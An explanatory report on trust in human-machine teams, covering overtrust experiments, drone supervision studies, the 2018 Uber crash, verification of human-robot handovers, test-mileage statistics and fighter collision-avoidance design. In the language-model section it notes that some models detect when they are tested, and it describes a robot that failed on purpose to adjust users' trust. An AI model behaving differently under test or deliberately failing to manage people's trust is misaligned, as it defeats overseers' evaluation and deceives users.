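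Sometimes a failure hardly affects how much people rely on a machine. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it navigated badly. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed towards an exit the participants had not used before. All 26 followed it, including those who had just watched it navigate badly. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in.

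The experiment measured behaviour, so it cannot show whether participants acted out of blind faith in robots. Some may have assumed that a university would not let its equipment lead them into a fire. Others may have thought that an emergency robot had information about the building that they lacked. People who reasoned in either of these ways in a real fire would still be in danger.

Language models can also lead people to trust particular answers too much. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to express the model's own degree of confidence, people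 estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Only the second improvement could take a team from 90 towards 98, and it depends on the model having some internal sign of when it is likely to be wrong. The participants were judging answers to test questions, with nothing to lose and no shared task, so the experiment is better evidence about confidence than about teamwork.

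### One faulty drone among four

A pilot who directs several drones has to decide how far to trust each one. If one drone makes mistakes, the pilot could lower their trust in that drone alone, which researchers call component-specific trust, or in all of them, which they call system-wide trust. Keller and Rice found in laboratory tasks that one unreliable aid lowered people's trust in reliable ones, which is now known as the pull-down effect.

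Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, tested this with 161 students who each supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to targets on their own, and software labelled each target as friendly or enemy. The students could look at a photograph of the target for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding, or accept the label without looking. For some students all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. Half the students were told each drone's accuracy in advance and, after every decision, whether they had been right.

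Students who had a faulty drone and no such information trusted all four drones about equally and checked their labels about equally often. Those with the information rated the faulty drone lower than the others. But their decisions were only slightly better, and the faulty drone still seemed to worsen their performance with the good ones. Measuring trust only by questionnaire would therefore have overstated how much the information helped.

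The uninformed students may have been acting rationally, since they had no way of knowing that the other three drones were perfect. When four machines run the same software, a fault in one is a sensible reason to check the rest, because they may share it. System-wide trust is a mistake only when the fault is confined to one machine, and users often can't tell whether it is.

Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues then tested the idea on experienced fighter pilots, in the experiment whose design Mator and Piper described. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that thirteen current and retired pilots each flew six scenarios with four Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the kind of drone that the F-22 pilot directed in 2026. In four of the scenarios, one drone lagged behind in formation before correcting itself. Pilots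 had 20 seconds to report the error before a controller told them about it over the headset.

The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others, but it took more mental effort to manage. Pilots reported less effort with drones they trusted more. The researchers had expected that giving the drones two different names, "Snake" and "Lion", as if they were different types, might help, but this made no detectable difference.

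Lyons cautioned that the result came from one study with a small sample and needed repeating. Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest pull-down effect. The comparison with the students also can't show that expertise made the difference. The pilots could see which drone had lagged, and if they missed it someone told them, so they were closer to Shaw's informed students than to the uninformed ones. Drifting out of position and returning is also a milder mistake than labeling a friendly vehicle as an enemy. A fairer test would give pilots and students the same task and the same information.

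### The Uber crash

Nobody could get hurt in these experiments, but the fatal Uber crash of 2018 shows how trust can fail on a real road. Investigators documented its timing almost to the hundredth of a second. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

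On the night of 18 March, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 mph in Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but could not settle on what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
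| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it |
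| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating someone who was walking steadily across the road as a new object, usually a stationary one. It never classified her as a pedestrian and had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its training prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

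The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back its braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert her. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not to make the impact less severe. By then the crash could not be prevented, so the system did not brake hard.

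Volvo's own safety systems might have helped. The car came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

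That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

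The operator was able to take over when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so an alert at that point would probably not have saved the pedestrian. Relying on the operator to take over could work only if she was already watching the road.

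People are very poor at watching for rare failures, and they become more likely to miss one as the automation improves, a problem researchers call automation complacency. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and each uneventful loop gave her more reason to trust it. Her trust may have been about right on average, since the car handled most of the road well, but it was badly wrong for one kind of event, a person crossing where the software did not account for pedestrians.

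The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It traced these to an inadequate safety culture, the shared habits and attitudes that shape how an organisation handles risk. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

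Two of Uber's decisions bear directly on trust. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators in each car to one, which let it run more cars. Uber had given operators a tablet that made it easier to note unusual events, but the remaining operator now had to both watch the road and make the notes. A second operator might also have noticed a colleague looking at a phone. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, so it knew that operators were getting distracted, but it didn't change the job that made distraction likely.

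### Were the car and the operator independent?

Lawless (2022), in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, used the NTSB's facts to argue that the car and its operator acted independently. He called them "an inferior team" and said the car should have recognised that the operator was complacent and come to a safe stop. *Trust and communication in human-machine teaming* likewise describes the two as operating independently, each unaware of what the other was doing. It also says the operator was looking at her tablet, as she told investigators, but data from the tablet and her phone showed otherwise.

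The car and its operator communicated poorly. The car had a camera facing the operator but did not use its images while driving, and the operator had no warning that the software was having trouble classifying something ahead. But the two were interdependent, not independent, because the design left emergencies to the operator and the car therefore held back its brakes, while she looked away from the road as the car drove. They failed in the same way as the hypothetical pilot and drone that wrongly predict each other's moves.

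Part of the disagreement is over the word "interdependence", which Lawless uses for members who share information and adjust to each other. But the disagreement also affects what an engineer should do. If the car and the operator were independent, the remedy is to connect them, but if they already depended on each other in ways that went unrecognized, it would also help to make the car less dependent on the operator.

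Uber did both when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, so the machine now monitored the person, much as Lawless recommends. Uber also ended the one-second delay, allowed the system to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable, and kept Volvo's safety systems on. These three changes would have given the pedestrian some protection even if the operator never looked up. They weaken the case that closer teamwork is the only answer, although by then Uber was testing the cars at no more than 25 mph, where false alarms matter less.

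### What trust research leaves out

The National Academies criticised research on trust in machines for neglecting the organisations around the machine, including how they set goals and settle conflicts between them. They also said the research often reduces trust to reliance, or to compliance with the machine's advice, when trust is also a process that develops over many encounters and affects whether people cooperate.

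The Uber case strongly supports the first criticism. An experiment with one person supervising one car could have shown that the operator would become complacent, but not that her employer had removed her colleague so it could run more cars, or that nobody was watching the recordings. A developer who studied only her trust might have redesigned the screen and left her alone with a tedious job.

The second criticism matters most when the person and the machine disagree about what to do. Most studies assume that the two share a goal. In a military operation, an AI system might redirect a drone to protect a distant unit because it has information that the local commander lacks. The commander could come to distrust it for abandoning the troops nearby, even if it never makes a technical error. Better information about its accuracy would not help, because the commander objects to its choice of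 which troops to protect.

The National Academies suggest describing such situations with tables of choices and outcomes, like the one for the pilot and the drone, to find where trust would change the result. They also propose giving people ways to direct a machine as well as explanations of what it is doing, and measuring cooperation alongside reliance. One possible measure is a "strain test", which a teammate passes by giving up something of its own to help another. The test works well for people, because their sacrifices reveal something about their intentions. The result is harder to interpret for a drone, which gives up its position or fuel because someone programmed it to, so a pilot who trusts it more afterwards is trusting its designers.

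## Why is a team harder to verify and validate than a machine?

A machine usually stays the same between tests, but the people working with it change. They learn how it behaves, relax when it works well and lose confidence when it fails. The human member makes each step of checking a system harder. Engineers generally specify what the system must do, build a model of it, show by proof or simulation that the model does it, test the real system with people, and monitor it in use.

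Current practice mostly leaves the person out. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers verify safety-critical software one component at a time, because they can't test every combination of failures, and leave the interactions between components to later tests of the whole system. In aviation, certifiers rely heavily on the human pilot to handle whatever the tests did not cover. The argument that the aircraft is safe therefore depends partly on a pilot whom nobody has verified. That argument also weakens as the automation improves, because pilots become complacent.

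### Specifying what the team must do

Verification needs a written specification, and many autonomous systems don't have a good one. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops, called the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck. It added that passing control between a machine and its operator can itself cause failures, so the requirements have to cover the handover too.

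Even a simple task is hard to specify. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) studied BERT 2, a humanoid robot that hands an object to a person as the two assemble a table together. The robot should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. One requirement read: "If the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object."

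Whether the robot met the requirement depended on how the researchers determined that a person was "ready". In a simulator, their automated checks relied on the robot's sensors to determine readiness, and the robot passed all 446 times. In trials with real people, the researchers judged readiness by watching, and the robot failed 10 times out of 98 because its sensors had missed people who were ready.

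The researchers also had to decide how often a handover should succeed. They chose 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory, based on estimates of what users in each place would accept. The specification therefore included an acceptance threshold before any testing had been done.

Other qualities that users care about have no agreed measure. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) sorts the qualities that make up trustworthiness into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics and "regulatability", meaning how easily a regulator can check and understand the system. Engineers have fairly mature ways to check whether software functions correctly, but standards for adaptability, cooperation and fairness still need work. The gap in standards for cooperation is serious for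 a team. Where standards are missing, Chance and colleagues want steering groups to decide which qualities matter most for each application.

Work on transparency has got further. IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE, defines measurable levels of transparency for five groups of stakeholders. Engineers can use it to write requirements for a new system or to assess an existing one.

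Chance and colleagues deliberately leave the user's own trust out of their assessment. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) includes that trust in the specification. It uses a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or eventually happen. An engineer could use such a language to require, for example, that a robot enter a shared workspace only once the person probably trusts it. No sensor measures trust, so the robot has to estimate it from what the person does.

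### Putting a person in the model

Probabilistic model checking is one formal method that can include a person. Engineers describe the system as a set of states and give the probability of each move from one state to another. A program then works through every state the system can reach and calculates the probability that a requirement holds. Unlike ordinary testing, which only samples the possible runs, model checking covers all of them, but only as the model represents them.

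Webster and colleagues wrote a model of about 300 lines for the PRISM model checker. Four parts of the model described the person (their decisions, gaze, hand pressure and hand position), four described the robot and its sensors, and one kept time. The modelled person activated the robot, answered it and then either stayed on the task or lost interest, with a probability the researchers could set.

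The researchers set the probability of the person losing interest to zero to study a typical user who was trying to succeed. They also assumed that the person always looked, touched and pulled correctly. Under these assumptions, PRISM calculated that more than 99.999% of handovers would succeed. A handover could fail only if the robot's sensors kept misreading the person until the robot timed out after 100 seconds.

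### Checking proof, simulation and experiment against each other

The researchers went further with an approach they call corroborative verification and validation, in which engineers compare the results of several methods and treat any disagreement as a sign of an error in a model, a requirement or a tool. Model checking is exhaustive but leaves out most of the physics. A simulator can include the physics and run the robot's real control software, but it covers only a sample of what might happen. Experiments are the most realistic and the most expensive, so engineers can run few of them.

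The three methods disagreed at first:

| Evidence, in order | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| First formal model | Almost 100% |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Trials with people | 88 of 100 |
| Corrected simulation | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Corrected formal model | 88.0% |

In the first simulation, the robot sometimes dropped the object, which nobody had included in the formal model. The simulation exaggerated the problem, as the real robot dropped the object in only 3 of 100 separate tests. Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 12 of these failed. The robot dropped the object in two and misjudged where the person's hand was in three. In the other seven, the person pulled more gently than the pressure sensor required. It is hard to say whether the robot or the person was at fault in those seven, because the same robot would probably have succeeded with someone who pulled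 harder.

The researchers corrected the simulator by making its robot handle objects more realistically and its simulated person sometimes pull more gently. The formal model was harder to fix. Putting in the measured sensor errors hardly changed its result, because the modelled robot could read its sensors again and again until they were right, whereas the researchers had measured errors per handover. With one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90%. They then added the drops, and a software crash that had appeared in one of the 500 simulations. The final figure is the chance that nothing goes wrong with the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip or the software:

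0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The researchers had tuned both the simulator and the formal model with data from the trials, so the three results were not independent and their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Testing with new volunteers would have been better. If the 100 handovers were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 80% and 94%, and running more simulations does not narrow that range. The results are still enough to conclude that the robot was good enough for the laboratory but not for the factory.

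The volunteers were also unusually well prepared. Eight of the ten worked or studied in robotics, and all of them practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. But their scores still ranged from six to ten out of ten, and a postdoctoral roboticist scored lowest.

A more serious gap was that the trials never tested the safety requirement that the robot must not hand over the object if the person is not ready, because every volunteer was ready every time. For the same reason, no sensor wrongly reported that someone was ready, so the researchers set the rate of that error to zero in the formal model. PRISM then calculated that the requirement held with a probability of 1. The calculation was correct, but the result was almost inevitable because the modelled person was always ready and the modelled sensors never made that error. A mathematical proof about a team therefore depends on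 accurate assumptions about the person.

### When the person changes

Webster and colleagues model a person who behaves the same way however well the robot performs. That assumption can be very misleading. In an invented example, a machine fails once in 1,000 tasks, and the person supervising it misses 10% of the failures. The team fails only when the machine fails and the person misses it. Engineers then make the machine ten times as reliable.

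| | Machine fails | Person misses | Team fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Better machine, as predicted | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Better machine, person relaxes | 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 6 in 100,000 |

A model that holds the person's behavior fixed predicts that the team will fail once in 100,000 times. But the person now sees failures a tenth as often, so they come to trust the machine more and check it less. If they miss 60% of its failures, rather than the 10% used in the model, the team fails six times as often as predicted.

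The team has still improved, but by a factor of about 1.7 instead of ten. If the engineers had made the machine only five times as reliable and the person had relaxed just as much, the team would have become worse, failing 12 times in 100,000 tasks, up from 10. The team gets worse whenever the person's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the machine's failure rate falls.

Engineers need to know how often people will miss a new machine's failures, which is difficult to measure. If the machine fails once in 10,000 tasks, it takes about a million tasks to see how someone handles 100 failures. Engineers can plant failures to save time, but a participant who sees one every 20 tasks will probably stay alert, so the test will make them look more reliable than they would be at work.

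*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) treats trust as a hidden, changing quantity that a robot estimates from the person's behaviour and considers when choosing its next action. The researchers tested this on a table-clearing task, with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. The robot built trust by moving low-risk objects first. It sometimes adjusted the person's trust by failing on purpose, because maximising trust did not always give the best team performance.

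Deliberate failure would be awkward to verify. An engineer who checked the robot alone would record a fault, even if the failure helped the team. Users might also object to a robot that makes mistakes on purpose to manage their trust, and could reasonably trust it less once they found out.

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) extends model checking to trust, with a logic in which engineers can write statements about what one team member believes about another. Engineers can use such methods to calculate the consequences of a person relaxing, but the 60% in the example has to come from observing people.

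### Testing the people along with the machine

Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an article for military testers, argue that testers must include the operators and test such a system more than once. Trust takes time to build, so a short trial mostly measures first impressions. They also cite research in which people did not begin to trust a system until it was right at least 70% to 85% of the time, depending on the task. An early prototype may be too unreliable for anyone to trust it too much, so testers can miss excessive trust until the machine is nearly finished.

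Lyons and colleagues propose making trust part of both verification and validation. They would verify a system's trustworthiness by checking whether designers, testers and users can each see what they need to know about it. Some of their criteria are:

| | Designer | Tester | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Can trace behaviour back to the code | Finds that performance meets the standard in diverse scenarios | Can anticipate what the system will do next |
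| Environment | Finds the sensors accurate across the specified range | Can trace changes in sensor data to changes in the surroundings | Knows how conditions affect what the system can do |
| Teamwork | Can trace transfers of control to sensor inputs | Finds that control passes at sensible moments | Learns from the system when it is safe to take over |

They would then validate the user's trust through training in varied scenarios, including poor communications links and moral dilemmas. Trainees start with a lot of help, which might include slowing the exercise down or pointing out why the machine is struggling, and they get less as they improve. By the end, they should be able to tell when they can trust the machine. The training would also test the machine, which is not ready for service if trained users still misjudge it.

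Lyons and colleagues propose this but report no trial of it. The proposal's strength is that a tester could score several of the criteria. For instance, a tester could ask the user before each task whether the machine will succeed, then compare the answers with what happens. That would be much more informative than asking whether the user finds the machine transparent. Razin and Alexander warn that explanations can overload or confuse people, and that the appearance of transparency alone can raise trust.

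The timing of a machine's words can also affect how much people trust it. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) in which a robot made navigation errors in a virtual building and later offered to lead people out in an emergency. Trust did not recover when the robot apologised or explained itself straight after the error, but it recovered completely when the robot said the same things just before people decided whether to follow it. A tester who checked only the wording would have missed this. The restored trust was not necessarily a good result either, since the robot was no better at navigating.

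Lyons and colleagues list the human's state as a sixth thing to make transparent, but they give no criteria for it. In a bidirectional team, the machine needs to recognise when its partner is tired or distracted, and testers would have to check whether it can.

### How much evidence is enough?

Testers must also decide how long to go on. Suppose that a system causes deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile and that the deaths are independent of each other. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then e<sup>−rn</sup>. A clean record is good evidence that the true rate is below *r* only if a system with a rate of *r* would be unlikely to produce one. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%. If *C* is the confidence required, then:

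e<sup>−rn</sup> = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C)/r

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied a nearly identical formula to American roads in their RAND report *Driving to Safety*. There were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

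That would show only that the cars were no more deadly than human drivers. If the acceptance threshold is ten times as safe, *r* is ten times smaller and the distance ten times longer, about 2.75 billion miles or 125 years for the same fleet. The confidence required also makes a difference:

| Acceptance threshold | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as human drivers | 64 million miles | 275 million | 422 million |
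| Five times as safe | 318 million | 1.4 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Ten times as safe | 636 million | 2.75 billion | 4.2 billion |

Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. Few passengers would accept so little confidence that a car is as safe as promised. How much testing is needed therefore depends on both how safe the public wants the system to be and how sure people want to be of that safety. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) adds a third factor, a safety margin. It starts from a somewhat higher death rate for human driving, requires autonomous vehicles to halve that rate, and then doubles the test distance, which gives 844 million miles.

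These figures apply only if the record is perfect. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would require a fleet to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die.

Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, pointed out that Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had published aerospace predecessors of RAND's argument almost 25 years earlier. In the same exchange, the safety researcher Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated because researchers have since found many further limits to such calculations. Mileage estimates also differ a lot. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists figures of 5 billion miles from RAND and Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye, for different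 levels of improvement, and criticises all three for using statistics that are inaccurate when crashes are few.

The US Army's Patriot missile system shows how far testing can fall short. In Iraq in 2003, it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had time to notice that the targets were not missiles and to stop the attack, but their training had taught them to trust the system. Tests before the war had involved tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties. If they flew 20,000, the system shot down one in 10,000, and testers would have needed about 30,000 passes without an error to rule out a rate that high. The operators in those tests would also have had to trust the system as much as the operators in Iraq did.

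The formula fits a team even less well than it fits a machine. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that such calculations assume a constant failure rate and independent events, and that software updates and changing surroundings can break these assumptions. A person who gradually relaxes breaks them too, because the early miles then make the team look safer than it will be later. Developers also usually test cars with a trained operator ready to take over, so the crash record reflects the car and a professional together and is weak evidence about the same car with an ordinary owner.

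Waymo's driverless cars avoid this problem because nobody is at the wheel. The 271 million miles that Loupia reported are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only to a record without deaths. Waymo's headline total of 841 fewer crashes than human drivers counts crashes with injuries, so we can't tell from it whether anyone died. The software has also changed over those miles, so they are not a test of a single system.

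### What can replace some of the miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone before they sell the cars. Engineers have three main ways to supplement test-driving, and each works less well when a person is part of the system.

**Proxy events** are common events that engineers count in place of rare ones. American drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles, so the formula needs only about 4 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. But engineers then have to assume that deaths fall at the same rate as the proxy. By March 2026, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers and 94% fewer that caused serious injury. For each airbag crash, it had about a third as many serious crashes as human drivers did (0.06/0.18). Airbag crashes would have understated Waymo's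 improvement in serious crashes, and for another machine a proxy could overstate the improvement. The results also don't carry over to every road. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

Testers can use proxies for a team too, such as how quickly a person takes over after an alert. The operator in the fatal Uber crash would probably have done well on that test, but she failed to watch the road when there was no alert.

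**Simulation** is good for finding faults that nobody thought to look for, such as the robot's software crash, and for repeating dangerous situations safely. But simulated miles can't count towards the 275 million until the simulator has been validated against reality. In BERT 2's simulator, the robot dropped objects far too often until the researchers measured the real one. People are harder to simulate than grippers because people in a simulator know that nobody's life is at risk.

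A **safety case** is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An engineer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence from tests, proofs or records. Chance and colleagues describe UL 4600, a standard that guides developers through a safety case for a fully automated vehicle, and AMLAS, a six-stage method for building safety evidence while developing a machine-learning component. Neither is designed around a human teammate. UL 4600 assumes a vehicle that needs no driver, and AMLAS bases its requirements on the component's performance and robustness.

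A safety case can still help a team by making its assumptions explicit. A safety case for Uber's test cars would have had to claim that operators watch the road. A critical reviewer could have rejected that claim because Uber had already caught some operators using phones. But a safety case can't supply missing evidence. Razin and Alexander explain that developers add arguments to cover situations they could not test, and some gap always remains between what they know and what might happen. Deciding how large a gap to tolerate is again a question of acceptable risk.

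### Monitoring the team in use

Since no test covers everything, some researchers want verification to continue after the system enters service. In runtime verification, software checks the system's behaviour against set rules while the system runs. Lyons and colleagues envisage machines that check themselves in this way, correct their behaviour when it breaks the rules and inform the operator. Chance and colleagues point out that nobody has yet solved how the checking software can determine what the right behaviour would have been.

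A monitor that watches only the machine would not detect the person becoming less attentive. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) proposes a design, illustrated with drones for emergency response, that also collects data on the person's workload and response times. If the person's responses slow down, the machine can change how often it sends alerts and what kind. This might reveal a rising miss rate before an accident happens. But each adjustment makes the team slightly different from the one engineers tested, and workers may not welcome a machine that continuously measures their attention.

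Engineers also need to monitor whether the human and the machine are working against each other. Cleland-Huang and colleagues cite the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, in which flight software acted on a false reading of the aircraft's angle and pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. The software could not detect the struggle. Engineers who checked the software only against its own rules might have found nothing wrong, since it was responding to the false reading as designed.

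### Language models as teammates

Language models make every step of this process harder, starting with the specification, because their tasks are open-ended. BERT 2 had one job and eight requirements, but nobody can list every input to an assistant that helps a commander to plan, summarise reports and draft orders. Whether a summary is good also depends on what the reader needs it for. Testers can sample such tasks but can't be sure that the sample resembles future work. Some models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

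Suppliers also replace models often, and evidence about the old version is less useful for judging the new one. Suppose a team completes 1,000 tasks a week and its model changes every 13 weeks. Even if nothing goes wrong in those 13,000 tasks, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 4,300. If the acceptance threshold is 1 in 100,000, the team would need to complete about 300,000 tasks without a failure, which would take nearly six years with the same version. Engineers can reuse some evidence if they can show that the new version behaves like the old one, but that takes testing too.

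When a model is updated, its user also has to relearn when to trust it. Someone who has spent three months learning that a model is weak on dates and reliable on place names has well-calibrated trust in that version, but the next version may get dates right and place names wrong. Even if it scores higher on every test of the model alone, the team could perform worse for a while because the user is still checking the dates and trusting the place names.

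## How did pilots' distrust shape an automatic collision avoidance system?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, is software that takes control of a fighter aircraft when it is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in September 2014, after about thirty years of development. Many pilots disliked the idea of a machine taking the controls from them, and they could switch the system off. So the engineers measured how late a recovery had to begin for pilots not to object, and made the software start no earlier than that.

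### Crashes that warnings did not prevent

Auto-GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a properly working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have lost track of which way is up, concentrated too hard on a target, or fainted because a tight turn drained the blood from their brain. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). They are probably so deadly because pilots who haven't noticed the ground don't know they need to eject, as they would after an engine failure.

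Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes an F-16 student who fainted in a turn of more than 8 g, which made him feel over eight times his normal weight. His jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. He was less than four seconds from death when Auto-GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a climb.

Ground-warning systems have prevented many crashes in aviation generally, but a Defense Department study of fighters and attack aircraft in 2005–06 found that the crash rate had not changed despite numerous warning systems. Niedober, Ho and colleagues explain why in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented pilot may hear it and still make the wrong manoeuvre. Warnings also tend to sound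 when there is no danger, so pilots turn them off.

### Why pilots resisted

Automatic recovery protects a pilot who can't respond, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. A false alarm from Auto-GCAS pulls the aircraft off course, perhaps during an attack, while a warning system would only make a noise. Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017), in *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, recall "fierce resistance" from pilots.

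Professional pride also contributed to the distrust. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues found that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash. They heard the phrase "CFIT weeds out the weak", with CFIT short for controlled flight into terrain. Several test pilots told them that the system would be good for their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves. Like the American drivers who mostly placed themselves in the top quarter, these pilots can't all be right, and even a skilled pilot can't steer away from the ground while unconscious.

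Brill and colleagues blame distrust for the system's late arrival and say it cost lives. But the delay had other causes. The first version, begun in 1984, measured height by radar and worked only in a limited range of flight conditions. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* points to data storage, which was not yet good enough for operational aircraft. By 1996 the Air Force had no more money for the work.

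Shapiro adds that the programme stopped in the 1990s because of faulty statistics. Pete Mapes, a colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, reviewed it in 2003 and found that the earlier analysis had not counted flying hours, so nobody could calculate a crash rate from it. After obtaining the hours, he argued that each dollar spent on Auto-GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft. Also in 2003, the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. The 2005–06 study concluded that fighters could meet that goal only with Auto-GCAS.

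Pilots' distrust may still have affected the system's funding. Koltai and colleagues learned that combat systems often get money ahead of safety systems, so supporters of Auto-GCAS marketed it as both. But the evidence can't show how many pilots would have lived if their colleagues had liked the idea sooner.

### Preventing the crash comes third

The designers worked to three requirements, ranked in this order:

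1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not impede.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without interference.
3. **Avoid collisions.** The system must manoeuvre the aircraft away from the ground.

The order of the requirements matters when they conflict. If the software is unsure whether an aircraft will clear a ridge, the surest way to prevent a crash is to pull up early. But if the pilot is flying close to the ridge on purpose, an early pull-up would spoil the mission.

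Ranking protection from hitting the ground last among the system's priorities can save more pilots if it makes them less likely to switch the system off. Suppose a cautious version would prevent every crash if it were always on, but its false alarms lead pilots to switch it off on 10% of the flights that would otherwise end in a crash. It then prevents 90% of crashes. A less cautious version that prevents 98%, and that pilots always leave on, does better. The cautious version does worse than this if pilots switch it off on more than 2% of those flights.

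### From a comfort limit to 1.5 seconds

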